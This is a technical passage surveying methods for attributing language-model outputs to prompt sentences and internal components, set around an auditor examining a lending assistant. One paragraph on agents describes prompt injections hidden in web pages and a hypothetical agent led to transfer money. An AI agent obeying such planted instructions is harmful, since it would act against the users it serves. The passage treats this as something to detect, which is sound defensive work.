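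Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a sentence that raises p from 0.50 to 0.90 can't also raise it by 0.40 when p is already 0.90. Logits are unbounded, which makes it more plausible that effects are additive on the logit scale.

To attribute one statement in the response, the auditor records the probability of that statement given the text before it. The same 32 runs can be used for every statement. However, an earlier statement can hide the context's influence on a later one. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so the method may fail to attribute it to any sentence in the context.

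The main tests used two language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three tasks: answering questions about a Wikipedia article, answering questions that require several documents, and summarising news. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how far the response's log-probability fell when they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of new random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and text similarity. Attention weights did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, so an auditor can't assume that a method that takes little compute and works on one model will work on another.

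A linear fit works well when a response depends on a few sentences with separate effects. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences about the weather in Antarctica. Two sentences accounted for almost all the variation, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each alone. In theory, the lasso needs a number of runs proportional to k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. If k stays the same, going from 98 sentences to 872 requires only about 1.5 times as many runs.

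Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that few sentences matter, but they counted a sentence as relevant only if deleting it alone changed the probability of the statement at least twofold. This test misses duplicated evidence even when the model relies on it, so it can undercount the relevant sentences.

They suspect that their linear model breaks down on duplicates, and a short calculation shows how. Suppose m sentences state the same fact and the logit falls by D only if all of them are missing. Removing one copy matters only when the other m − 1 are already absent, which has probability 1/2ᵐ⁻¹. Without the lasso's penalty, each copy's coefficient is therefore D/2ᵐ⁻¹. With two copies, each gets D/2, which is better than the zero that leave-one-out gives. With five, each gets D/16, and the penalty may reduce that to zero. All five copies are missing in only one of 32 random subsets on average,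 so the fit has almost no data on what happens without the fact.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few of the random deletions and checking how well the scores predict their effects. A good result shows that the scores work for prompts with about half their sentences missing, but not necessarily for the full prompt with one sentence removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried scoring words instead of sentences, and suspect that a linear model is less faithful there because words depend on each other more strongly.

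### Fewer and cheaper runs

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses three methods to calculate or approximate leave-one-out scores with less computation. One method stores the model's internal results for the text before a deleted sentence and reuses them. This should halve the computation, and in practice made it 1.6 times faster. Another scores whole paragraphs first, then scores sentences only in the most important ones. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, paragraph scores correlated at 0.97 with the sums of their sentences' scores.

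The third saving comes from using a smaller model of the same family to calculate the probability of the large model's response after each deletion. On questions that require several documents, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Combining the methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. Scoring a response then took a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it, and the scores were still closer to exact leave-one-out than those from ContextCite or the other methods compared.

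A method does well in that comparison if it agrees with leave-one-out, even where leave-one-out gives duplicated evidence a score of zero. If the paragraph step gives a paragraph a high score but all its sentences score near zero, the sentences probably repeat each other. Scores from a smaller model also describe that model, which may know fewer facts than the deployed model and depend more on the context. An auditor can use the smaller model to find candidate sentences and then rescore them with the deployed model, as Liu and colleagues do in one version of their method.

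Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of runs required need not, in principle, grow with the length of the prompt. They give each token a variable w between 0 (fully present) and 1 (deleted), and write the output as a Taylor series in these variables. The output is *stable* if, for every B > 0 and every degree r ≥ 1, the square root of the sum of the squared degree-r coefficients is at most α(B)/Bʳ, where α(B) does not depend on the length of the prompt. Stability therefore rules out cases where the number of tokens with a large individual effect keeps growing as the prompt gets longer.

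For a stable output, the algorithm estimates all the leave-one-out scores to within an error proportional to ε, with probability 0.99, using a number of calls proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε

Backpropagation gives the first-order effect of every token at once. The algorithm then estimates the higher-order effects from random combinations of the dials, and individually deletes the few tokens whose estimates are most uncertain. For ε = 0.01 the expression is about 215, whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a million, though the theorem multiplies it by an unstated constant. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm of this type can do better by more than a constant factor.

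Each call takes more compute than an ordinary run and requires gradients, so an auditor with only an online interface can't use the method. The evidence that real models are stable is also limited. Liaw and colleagues tested a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on a small retrieval task and found that the coefficients shrank in a way consistent with stability.

### Interactions between parts of a prompt

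In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are each negative but together make the sentence positive. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, report that methods with one score per word give both words positive scores, which hides how they work together. A fuller description adds terms for pairs, triples and larger groups. If S is the set of features that remain in the prompt, any output f(S) equals

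f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)

where the sum covers every possible group T and |S ∩ T| is the number of its members that remain. This is a *Fourier expansion*, and each F(T) is a fixed number that the analyst has to estimate. For the landlord's letter and the bank statement, with an output of 1 if the model reports missed payments and 0 otherwise, the terms are:

| Rule | F(none) | F(letter) | F(statement) | F(both) |
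|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either record is enough | ¾ | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ |
| The model needs both records | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ | ¼ |

A linear fit to random deletions gives each feature a coefficient of −2F, which is the same ½ under both rules as before. But the sign of the last term shows whether the records duplicate or complete each other.

With 1,000 features there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groups, so the method needs two assumptions. Nearly all the F(T) must be close to zero (*sparsity*), and the large ones must involve few features, usually fewer than five. SPEX deletes features in patterns that sum the terms into separate bundles, most with no more than one large term. Further deletions flip the sign of that term in a pattern that identifies its group. The technique comes from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, while earlier methods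 that list every group can handle only about 20.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering tasks, using language models with up to 3 billion parameters. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20 per cent more faithful than methods that give each feature one score, where faithfulness is the share of variance explained under random masking. In a context of 128 sentences, the group of three that SPEX ranked as most important was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. But SPEX can fail if the output is not sparse, and it needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 features.

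Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs about tenfold by using another regularity. In the outputs they examined, important groups usually contained important smaller groups, and over 80 per cent of the subsets formed by dropping one member were also among the largest terms. Decision trees are well suited to this pattern because they split on one feature before splitting on others that matter alongside it. ProxySPEX runs the model on random subsets, fits a collection of small trees to the results and calculates the Fourier terms from them. About 200 terms were enough to match the full set of trees.

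Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than the lasso. As Butler and colleagues added runs, ProxySPEX kept improving but the lasso stopped, because a linear model cannot represent interactions. They used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 sentences. ContextCite uses 32, so it is a sensible first step, and an auditor can move to ProxySPEX if the linear scores predict the effects of new deletions badly. ProxySPEX works less well when a group of features matters but its smaller subsets do not, as in the product of two features that each take the value −1 or +1.

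Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study a reasoning error. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that a runaway trolley was heading *away* from five people, and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92 per cent of the time. SPEX found a strong negative interaction among "trolley" (both times it appeared), "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the famous version of the puzzle. An auditor could test that explanation by describing the same situation without those words.

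### Realistic failures and the actions of agents

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and *agent* tasks, in which a model takes many steps and uses software tools. The 300 agent failures had an average input of 12,374 tokens. Leave-one-out would need one run per token for each failure, so Tan and colleagues instead used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain the difference between the model's raw scores for a wrong token and for a correct alternative.

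The method requires a single token at which the model went wrong. Four language models each proposed a token, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. The alternative token also had to put the model back on a correct path, and the wrong token's raw score had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which means the model favoured the wrong token by odds of at least 2.7 to 1. These conditions held for 17 per cent of the agent failures, 41 per cent of the mathematics failures and about 20 per cent of the failures in the other two tests. Tan and colleagues conclude that the method gives useful information about some failures but does not apply to all. The usable cases are also not typical, because they exclude failures that build up gradually and have no single decisive token.

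Auditors of agents also need to find *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions and checked whether ContextCite gave them the highest score. It did so for 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, the rates were 90 per cent for 20 handwritten attacks and 85 per cent for 22 attacks optimised by an algorithm, although the researchers claim over 95 per cent for both kinds in the paper's summary. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite had found a real cause of the refusal.

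These tests concern a single response, but an agent's action may depend on the prompt through several earlier steps. Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction, writes a plan to transfer money, and then makes the transfer. If the auditor deletes the page but keeps the plan, the probability of the transfer may hardly change, because the plan already calls for it. To measure the page's full effect, the auditor has to delete it and let the agent repeat every later step. Because outcomes can vary between runs, the auditor should compare rates, such as 18 transfers in 20 runs with the page and 1 in 20 without it. The tools must also return the same results each time, or a change in one of them, such as a weather forecast, could be mistaken for an effect of the page.

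### Checking a model's own account

Asking the model which sentences influenced it would take much less computation than ablation. Many systems already cite their sources, but Kang and colleagues point out that a model's explanation is another output, with the same limitations as its original answer. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that answers from search assistants, including Bing Chat, often contained unsupported statements and inaccurate citations. That study tested whether the cited sources supported the answers, which a source can do without having influenced them.

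Ablation can directly test whether part of a prompt influenced the output. Neither ContextCite nor AttriBoT compares its method with the model's own citations, so their results do not show how accurate those citations are. Both also used open models rather than the largest commercial ones. Liaw and colleagues cite a 2025 method that trains models to give better citations by rewarding them according to ablation results. If it works, it would show that a model can learn to cite influential text, but citations from models without this training would still need to be tested separately.

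An auditor could ask the lender's assistant which two sentences in the file most influenced its response, then delete them and measure how far the response's log-probability falls. The auditor would compare this with the fall after deleting ContextCite's top two sentences and the average fall after deleting random pairs. If deleting the named pair lowers the log-probability no more than deleting random pairs does, the assistant's account is wrong or the file repeats the same evidence elsewhere. Deleting the repetitions as well would distinguish these cases. The auditor should also give the file and the response to a second model and ask it to guess which sentences mattered. If its guesses are just as good, the assistant may have produced its account by reading the text, without any special knowledge of its own processing.

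The auditor also needs to look for influences that the model's explanations leave out. One way is to add a sentence that should be irrelevant, such as "The branch manager expects a refusal", and generate responses with and without it. If refusals become more common and the model's explanations never mention the manager, the explanations are incomplete. Unlike a score based on the probability of a fixed response, this test needs only an ordinary online interface, so it works on commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable.

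## Ablating and patching components inside a network

Deleting the landlord's letter can show that a language model's recommendation depended on it, but not which parts of the network carried the information to the output. An auditor with access to the model's weights can investigate this by replacing the output of one component and rerunning the rest of the network.

### The residual stream and five replacement rules

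A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. Each head and each feed-forward block calculates an output from these lists and adds it to the token's list. After the last layer, the model rescales the resulting list and converts it into a raw score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token.

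To ablate a component, the analyst replaces its output before adding it to the stream:

- *Zero ablation* uses zeros.
- *Mean ablation* uses the component's average output over a set of prompts.
- *Resample ablation* uses its output on another prompt, chosen at random.
- *Optimal ablation* uses the constant that gives the lowest average loss, which the analyst finds by gradient descent.
- *Activation patching* uses its output on a matched prompt that differs in one chosen respect. (Some papers use this name for all five rules.)

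For the lender's assistant, the matched prompt could be the same file with a letter saying that the applicant always paid on time. The auditor saves a head's output on this file, then substitutes it for the head's output when running the original file. Suppose the logit of "decline" normally exceeds that of "approve" by 3.0, and the patch reduces the gap to 1.2. The head then accounts for much of the effect of changing the letter. A head that carries only the applicant's income would score zero, even if the recommendation depends heavily on income, because her income is the same in both files.

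### How much the replacement changes the score

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two reasons why ablation can harm a model's predictions. *Deletion* removes information about the prompt. *Spoofing* adds misleading information, for example when a component's output is replaced with one resampled from a prompt about a different person. Setting the output to zero can also add misleading information if the component's output is never close to zero in normal use.

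Optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss, was proposed because it minimizes spoofing. A random replacement that ignores the prompt has an expected loss equal to an average over constants, which cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant. Any loss under zero, mean or resample ablation beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

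Li and Janson compared the rules on GPT-2 Small using *indirect object identification* (IOI), a task with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". For activation patching, the matched prompts had different names. The table gives the results for attention heads and feed-forward blocks, with the loss measured against the full model's predictions.

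| Rule | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this rule (median component) | Rank correlation with activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Resample | 18% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Activation patching | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.91 |

For the median component, zeroing the output did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant. Zero ablation also ranked the components most differently, so an auditor cannot correct its scores by rescaling them. Optimal ablation is limited because the analyst fits the constant to one task, so the constant can carry general information about that task, such as that the next word is a name. The score then measures only what the component contributes about the particular prompt.

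The replacement rule should matter even more in a *keep-only* test, where the analyst ablates everything except a small set of components and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Li and Janson report that when they ablated everything outside a small subnetwork, replacing the ablated components with optimal constants gave a much lower loss than even activation patching did.

Removing a set of components tests whether they are necessary for a prediction, and keeping only that set tests whether they are sufficient. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) ran both tests on a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small, counting individual feed-forward units and attention channels as components. A typical prediction changed when he removed 13 components, but eight were enough to produce it when everything else at that token's position was set to zero. Eight randomly chosen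 components were not enough for any of 115 predictions. The network still ran normally at earlier positions, so the eight components did not do the whole computation. When Oskin traced the dependencies all the way back, a prediction depended on 1 to 3 per cent of the model.

Oskin also shows that the number of components that count as important depends on how the analyst adds up contributions. Contributions to a logit can be positive or negative, and across 18 models the negative ones totalled a median of seven times the net. If the positive contributions total 8 and the negative ones 7, the net is 1, and a component that adds 0.9 supplies 90 per cent of the net but only 6 per cent of the total size of all contributions, 15. Oskin needed between 3,000 and 200,000 components to explain one prediction when counting by total size, but only dozens when counting by net. The smaller set is easier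 to read, but it leaves out large contributions that cancel. The removal and keep-only tests are better evidence that a small set matters.

### Self-repair

Because the residual stream is a sum, each component has a *direct effect* on a token's logit, the part that comes from the component's own output. Its *total effect* is the change in the logit when the analyst ablates the component and lets every later layer recalculate. The total effect is often smaller because later layers compensate, which researchers call *self-repair*.

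Suppose an attention head adds 1.0 to the logit of the correct token. In one network, a later head adds 0.7 to that logit only when the first head is missing. In another, a later feed-forward block subtracts 70 per cent of what the first head adds.

| | Head's direct effect | Later component, normal run | Later component, head ablated | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
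| Erasure | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

Ablation gives 0.3 in both networks. In the network with a backup, this understates the head's contribution, because the head supplied the full 1.0 in the normal run. This is another case of the "or" rule. In the network with erasure, 0.3 fairly measures the head's net influence, and the direct effect is misleading. An auditor can distinguish the two cases by checking what the later component did in the normal run.

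In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found both patterns in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced a layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and recorded how the direct effects of later layers changed. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model was trained without *dropout*, which randomly disables parts of a network, so dropout cannot have caused the effect.

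Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation there came from feed-forward blocks that subtracted less than usual. This is the erasure case, so the 92 per cent figure is not evidence that other layers took over layer 23's function.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is ablated and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in Pythia-1B showed partial self-repair on average over a million tokens. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the logit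 rose after the ablation.

Part of the repair needs no response from any later head or block. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the new scale S′ is smaller and the remaining contributions grow:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

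If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the scale shrank in 91 per cent of cases under resample ablation and in every case under zero ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed.

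Some of the remaining repair comes from a few neurons in later feed-forward blocks. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last block often offset 10 per cent of a head's direct effect. But different neurons do this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. An auditor therefore cannot reuse one list of backup neurons for every prompt.

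Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair does limited harm to searches for important components, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. This is reasonable for finding the main components, but less reassuring for an auditor who wants to report that a component plays no part, because near-complete repair also gives a score near zero.

### When ablation overstates a component

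Ablation can also overstate a component's contribution if removing the component removes something else with it. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) demonstrates this with convolutional networks that label each position in a sequence, such as a genome. Some of the layers in these networks, or *blocks*, let the network combine information from more distant positions. An engineer can test how much these blocks matter by removing them from the trained network or by training a new network without them.

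On simulated genomes, removing the blocks from a trained network reduced accuracy 8.3 times as much as retraining without them, and on real human genomes 16.1 times as much. The blocks contained normalisation layers that calculated an average and a spread over the whole sequence, which gave every position a summary of all the others. Removing the blocks removed part of the path that carried this summary, while a network trained without them got the summary from its remaining normalisation layers. In one synthetic task, a network whose convolutions reached only nine positions scored 0.967. The highest possible score was 0.548 using those nine positions alone and 0.976 using the whole sequence.

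Ablating a component and retraining without it gave nearly the same results when the network normalised each position separately. Transformers normally do this, so Tian's figures do not apply to most language models. Ablation and retraining still measure different things in those models, just as removing an input feature from a trained model differs from retraining without it, as LOCO does.

### Attribution patching

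Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters can have 2.7 billion neuron outputs to patch. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects of all these patches at once.

Let M(a) be the quantity of interest, such as the gap between two logits, as a function of one component's output a. Let a′ be the component's output on the matched prompt, and let δ = a′ − a. Activation patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a). A Taylor expansion gives

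M(a + δ) − M(a) = δ·∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where ∇M is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. It is gradient times difference, with a component's output as the feature and the matched prompt as the baseline. Two ordinary runs supply every a and a′, and one backward pass supplies every gradient.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to *edges*, the connections between components. They point out that the method fails if M measures the distance between the patched and original output distributions. Before patching, this distance is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and every edge scores zero. Using the difference between two logits as M avoids this.

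They checked the estimates against activation patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The two sets of scores were only weakly related, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded from this that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope alone does not support that conclusion, because it can be explained by scatter. With these values of R² and slope, the two sets of scores have almost the same spread, so swapping the axes and refitting the line would also give a slope of about a half, for the same reason. Their plots for individual edges do show overestimates, but only for a few outliers.

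Despite the poor fit, attribution patching was better than a slower search based on activation patching at recovering the edges that earlier researchers had identified, on two of three tasks. Inaccurate scores can still identify the important edges if they rank the edges roughly correctly. The comparison is limited because the earlier researchers may have made mistakes.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

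In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify two common reasons important components get scores near zero. The first is saturation, which affects gradients generally. An attention head calculates its weights by comparing a *query* vector from one token with a *key* vector from each token that the first can attend to. If only one key changes, its attention weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s depends on how well the key matches the query. At s = 6 the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero.

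Suppose a patch moves s from 6 to −2. The attention weight falls by 0.88, but attribution patching multiplies the slope at s = 6, which is 0.0025, by −8 and predicts a fall of 0.02. AtP* improves on this by recalculating the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Recalculating them for all the queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs. In a test on Pythia-12B with prompts about cities, AtP* found many of the components that attribution patching had missed.

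The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a component's direct effect is 1.00 and its effect through later layers is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the second part by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −0.90, the component scores 1.00, which raises its average. The averaged score is therefore useful for finding candidates, but it no longer estimates the total effect. Kramár and colleagues recommend checking the top candidates with activation patching, then patching random groups of the other components to put an upper bound on any missed effect.

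### Second-order terms and exact measurements

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ. An extra backward pass gives Hδ without computing the whole matrix H. For large patches, they divide the move from a to a′ into steps and recalculate both terms at each one. The attention example shows why the steps matter:

| Method | Estimated change in attention weight |
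|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.02 |
| With second-order term, one step | −0.10 |
| With second-order term, five steps | −0.92 |
| Exact | −0.88 |

The next table gives their results on language models. The error is an average over the five components with the largest true effects, given as a share of the range of true effects. In the factual tasks, the model completes a statement of fact.

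| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 61% | 57% | 57% |

One correction step can make the estimate worse, as it did for Pythia-410M. On factual prompts, even five steps left most of the error. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, both the five-step correction and integrated gradients with ten points had an error of 41 per cent on these prompts. Both methods should converge on the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so two large, nearly equal errors suggest a cause other than curvature.

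A high ratio of the second-order term's size to the first-order estimate can also be a sign that the estimate is unreliable. In the attention example this ratio is about 4. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, this threshold flagged 40 per cent of all components, and nearly two thirds of the flags were false alarms.

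Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises in the network after the patched component, so corrections based only on the component itself cannot work. They show that a correction based on a neuron's own curvature does badly. However, they do not compare their method with AtP*, which scores different units and recalculates attention exactly, so their results do not show which is better for queries and keys.

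Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that attribution-patching errors on one prompt often have the same sign. They patch a representative sample of components, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for unmeasured components. They use the remaining runs to patch the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, their method reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent across three tasks, compared with using the same computation to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

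The gains are larger when the auditor wants average effects over many prompts, because the estimate for each component tends to be wrong in the same way across prompts. Corrections learned from earlier factual prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. According to the paper's projections, the method saves more computation than it takes to learn the corrections within a few thousand prompts. An auditor examining one refused application would have to use the single-prompt version.

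### How well the selected circuits reproduce the model

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that is supposed to account for how a model does a task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark for methods that find circuits. It covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about objects' colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset, on four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark keeps the circuit, replaces everything else with its output on a matched prompt, and calculates

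faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the matched prompt's answer. If the gap is 4 for the full model, −1 with everything replaced and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8.

Mueller and colleagues repeat this for circuits of many sizes and calculate two summaries. The *circuit-model distance* is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. The *circuit performance ratio* is the average faithfulness itself, and higher is better. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report both for baseline methods and for new entries from three teams. These are some of the baseline distances:

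| Method for scoring edges | GPT-2, IOI | Llama, IOI | Llama, easy science | Llama, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching with mean outputs | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching with matched prompts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients over internal outputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

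The distances for IOI are close to zero, but researchers have studied that task more than almost any other. On the hard science questions, which are closer to what an auditor would examine, no method in the table got below 0.18. Matched prompts did better than mean outputs in every column, but the test favours them because it also uses matched prompts to replace everything outside the circuit.

An auditor who wants to explain a model's behaviour should use the distance rather than the performance ratio. On IOI, the best entry for GPT-2 averaged the scores of four methods and had a performance ratio of 2.43. Its circuits therefore favoured the correct answer more than twice as strongly as the full model does, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that reduce the model's preference for that answer. The same method's distance was only 0.03, but it must have selected different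 circuits for that measure, because an average faithfulness of 2.43 implies a distance of at least 1.43.

More accurate scores for single edges do not guarantee a better circuit. Patching every edge individually gave a performance ratio of 2.30 for GPT-2 on IOI, higher than the 1.85 from an approximation, integrated gradients over inputs. For Qwen-2.5, individual patching did worse than the approximation, at 1.21 compared with 1.63. Self-repair and other interactions may be part of the reason, since a circuit test replaces thousands of edges at once.

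Circuits can also vary with the prompts used to find them. One team in the shared task found that some edges had positive scores on some prompts for a task and negative scores on others. The team repeatedly resampled the prompts, dropped edges whose sign was unstable, and changed how it selected edges from the remaining scores. Together, these changes gave distances of 0.01 to 0.08 on most of the tasks it entered, but 0.45 for Llama on multiple-choice questions, where ordinary attribution patching gave 0.09. An auditor can do the same resampling and report how often each component is selected.

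A faithful circuit may not be specific to the behaviour being studied. Components that the model needs for any English sentence can be necessary for IOI without doing anything specific to names. Oskin's random sets of eight components rule out one trivial explanation, that any small set would give the same result. To test specificity, the auditor should also ablate the circuit on unrelated tasks and check whether performance on them drops.

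The choice of matched prompt also limits what a circuit can explain. Mueller and colleagues note that if the matched prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit explains why the model prefers the correct name to a random name, which is narrower than explaining how it produces the correct name. In the lender's case, a circuit found by changing the landlord's letter would explain how the model responds to missed payments, so the auditor's report should not describe it as the model's mechanism for declining loans.

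## How stable an attribution is, and what stability shows

Resampling the prompts can change which components an auditor finds in a circuit, and scores for input features can change in similar ways. An auditor can test for stability in three situations:

- The lender retrains its network. Do the scores stay the same across models that predict equally well?
- The input changes slightly. Do the scores stay the same if the prediction does?
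- The auditor shows the network only the top-scoring features, then reveals some of the others. Does the prediction stay the same?

### Across equally good models

The *Rashomon set* of a model class contains every model in the class whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the lowest. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one incident. In 2019 Fisher, Rudin and Dominici introduced *model class reliance*, the range of a feature's permutation importance over the set.

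For a linear model, an auditor can calculate this range exactly. Suppose the best model adds rent and the district's rent level, each with a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1, and ε is 0.05. Rent's importance then ranges from 1.2 to 3.0 if the features are independent, and from 0.5 to 4.6 if their correlation is 0.9. Correlation widens the range because shifting weight from one feature to the other reduces accuracy only slightly. The lower end is still above zero, so every linear model in the set uses rent.

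Nobody can list all the good networks of a given architecture, but an auditor can sample them:

1. Train at least ten networks with the lender's own code, using different random seeds and resampled rows.
2. Discard any network whose held-out loss exceeds the lowest by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.
3. Score the remaining networks with the same method, replacement rule and test rows.
4. Report each feature's lowest and highest score, and how often the order of important pairs changes.

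The true range is probably wider, because ordinary training is not designed to find extreme cases. The auditor can look for the lower end by training a network with a penalty for responding to postcode. If the network's loss stays within the tolerance, the lender could have had an equally accurate model that hardly uses postcode.

Resampling the rows, as stability selection also does, matters because the Rashomon set itself can vary a lot between samples. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, resampled a 124-row dataset 500 times, and the number of models in the set ranged from ten to over ten thousand. In one resample, a feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, which suggests that some good models do without it. In another, the same feature's importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that all the good models need it.

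For each resample, their own method calculates the share of the Rashomon set in which the feature's importance is at most k, and then it averages these shares across resamples. If the share is 5 out of 10 models in one resample and 1,000 out of 10,000 in another, the average is 30 per cent. Pooling all the models would give about 10 per cent, because the larger set would dominate. Repeating the calculation for every k gives a full distribution of importance, so the auditor can report a median as well as a range.

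Donnelly and colleagues connect this distribution with the process that generated the data by assuming that models with a similar loss to that process also have similar feature importances. This assumption fails when two columns are identical, because a model that uses only the first column has the same loss as a model that uses only the second, but the importances of the two columns are swapped.

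Paillard and colleagues recommend averaging the networks' predictions and then scoring the combined model. They show that the error in an estimated loss comes mainly from the model's *excess risk*, which is how much worse it predicts than the best possible model, and from the sampling error of a finite test set. Averaging predictions reduces the excess risk for losses such as squared error, while averaging the separate networks' scores leaves it unchanged. If the true probability of default is 0.20 and two networks predict 0.15 and 0.25, each is off by 0.05, but their average is correct.

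Averaging the scores of several models can give a different result from scoring the averaged model. Suppose one network uses only rent and another uses only an exact copy of it, each with a coefficient of 1. Rent's permutation importance is 2 in the first network and 0 in the second, so its average score is 1. Averaging the two networks into one model gives each column a coefficient of 0.5, and rent then scores 0.5. Neither score describes the network that the lender runs. Averaging models is a good way to learn about the data, but it describes deployed behaviour only if the lender deploys the averaged model.

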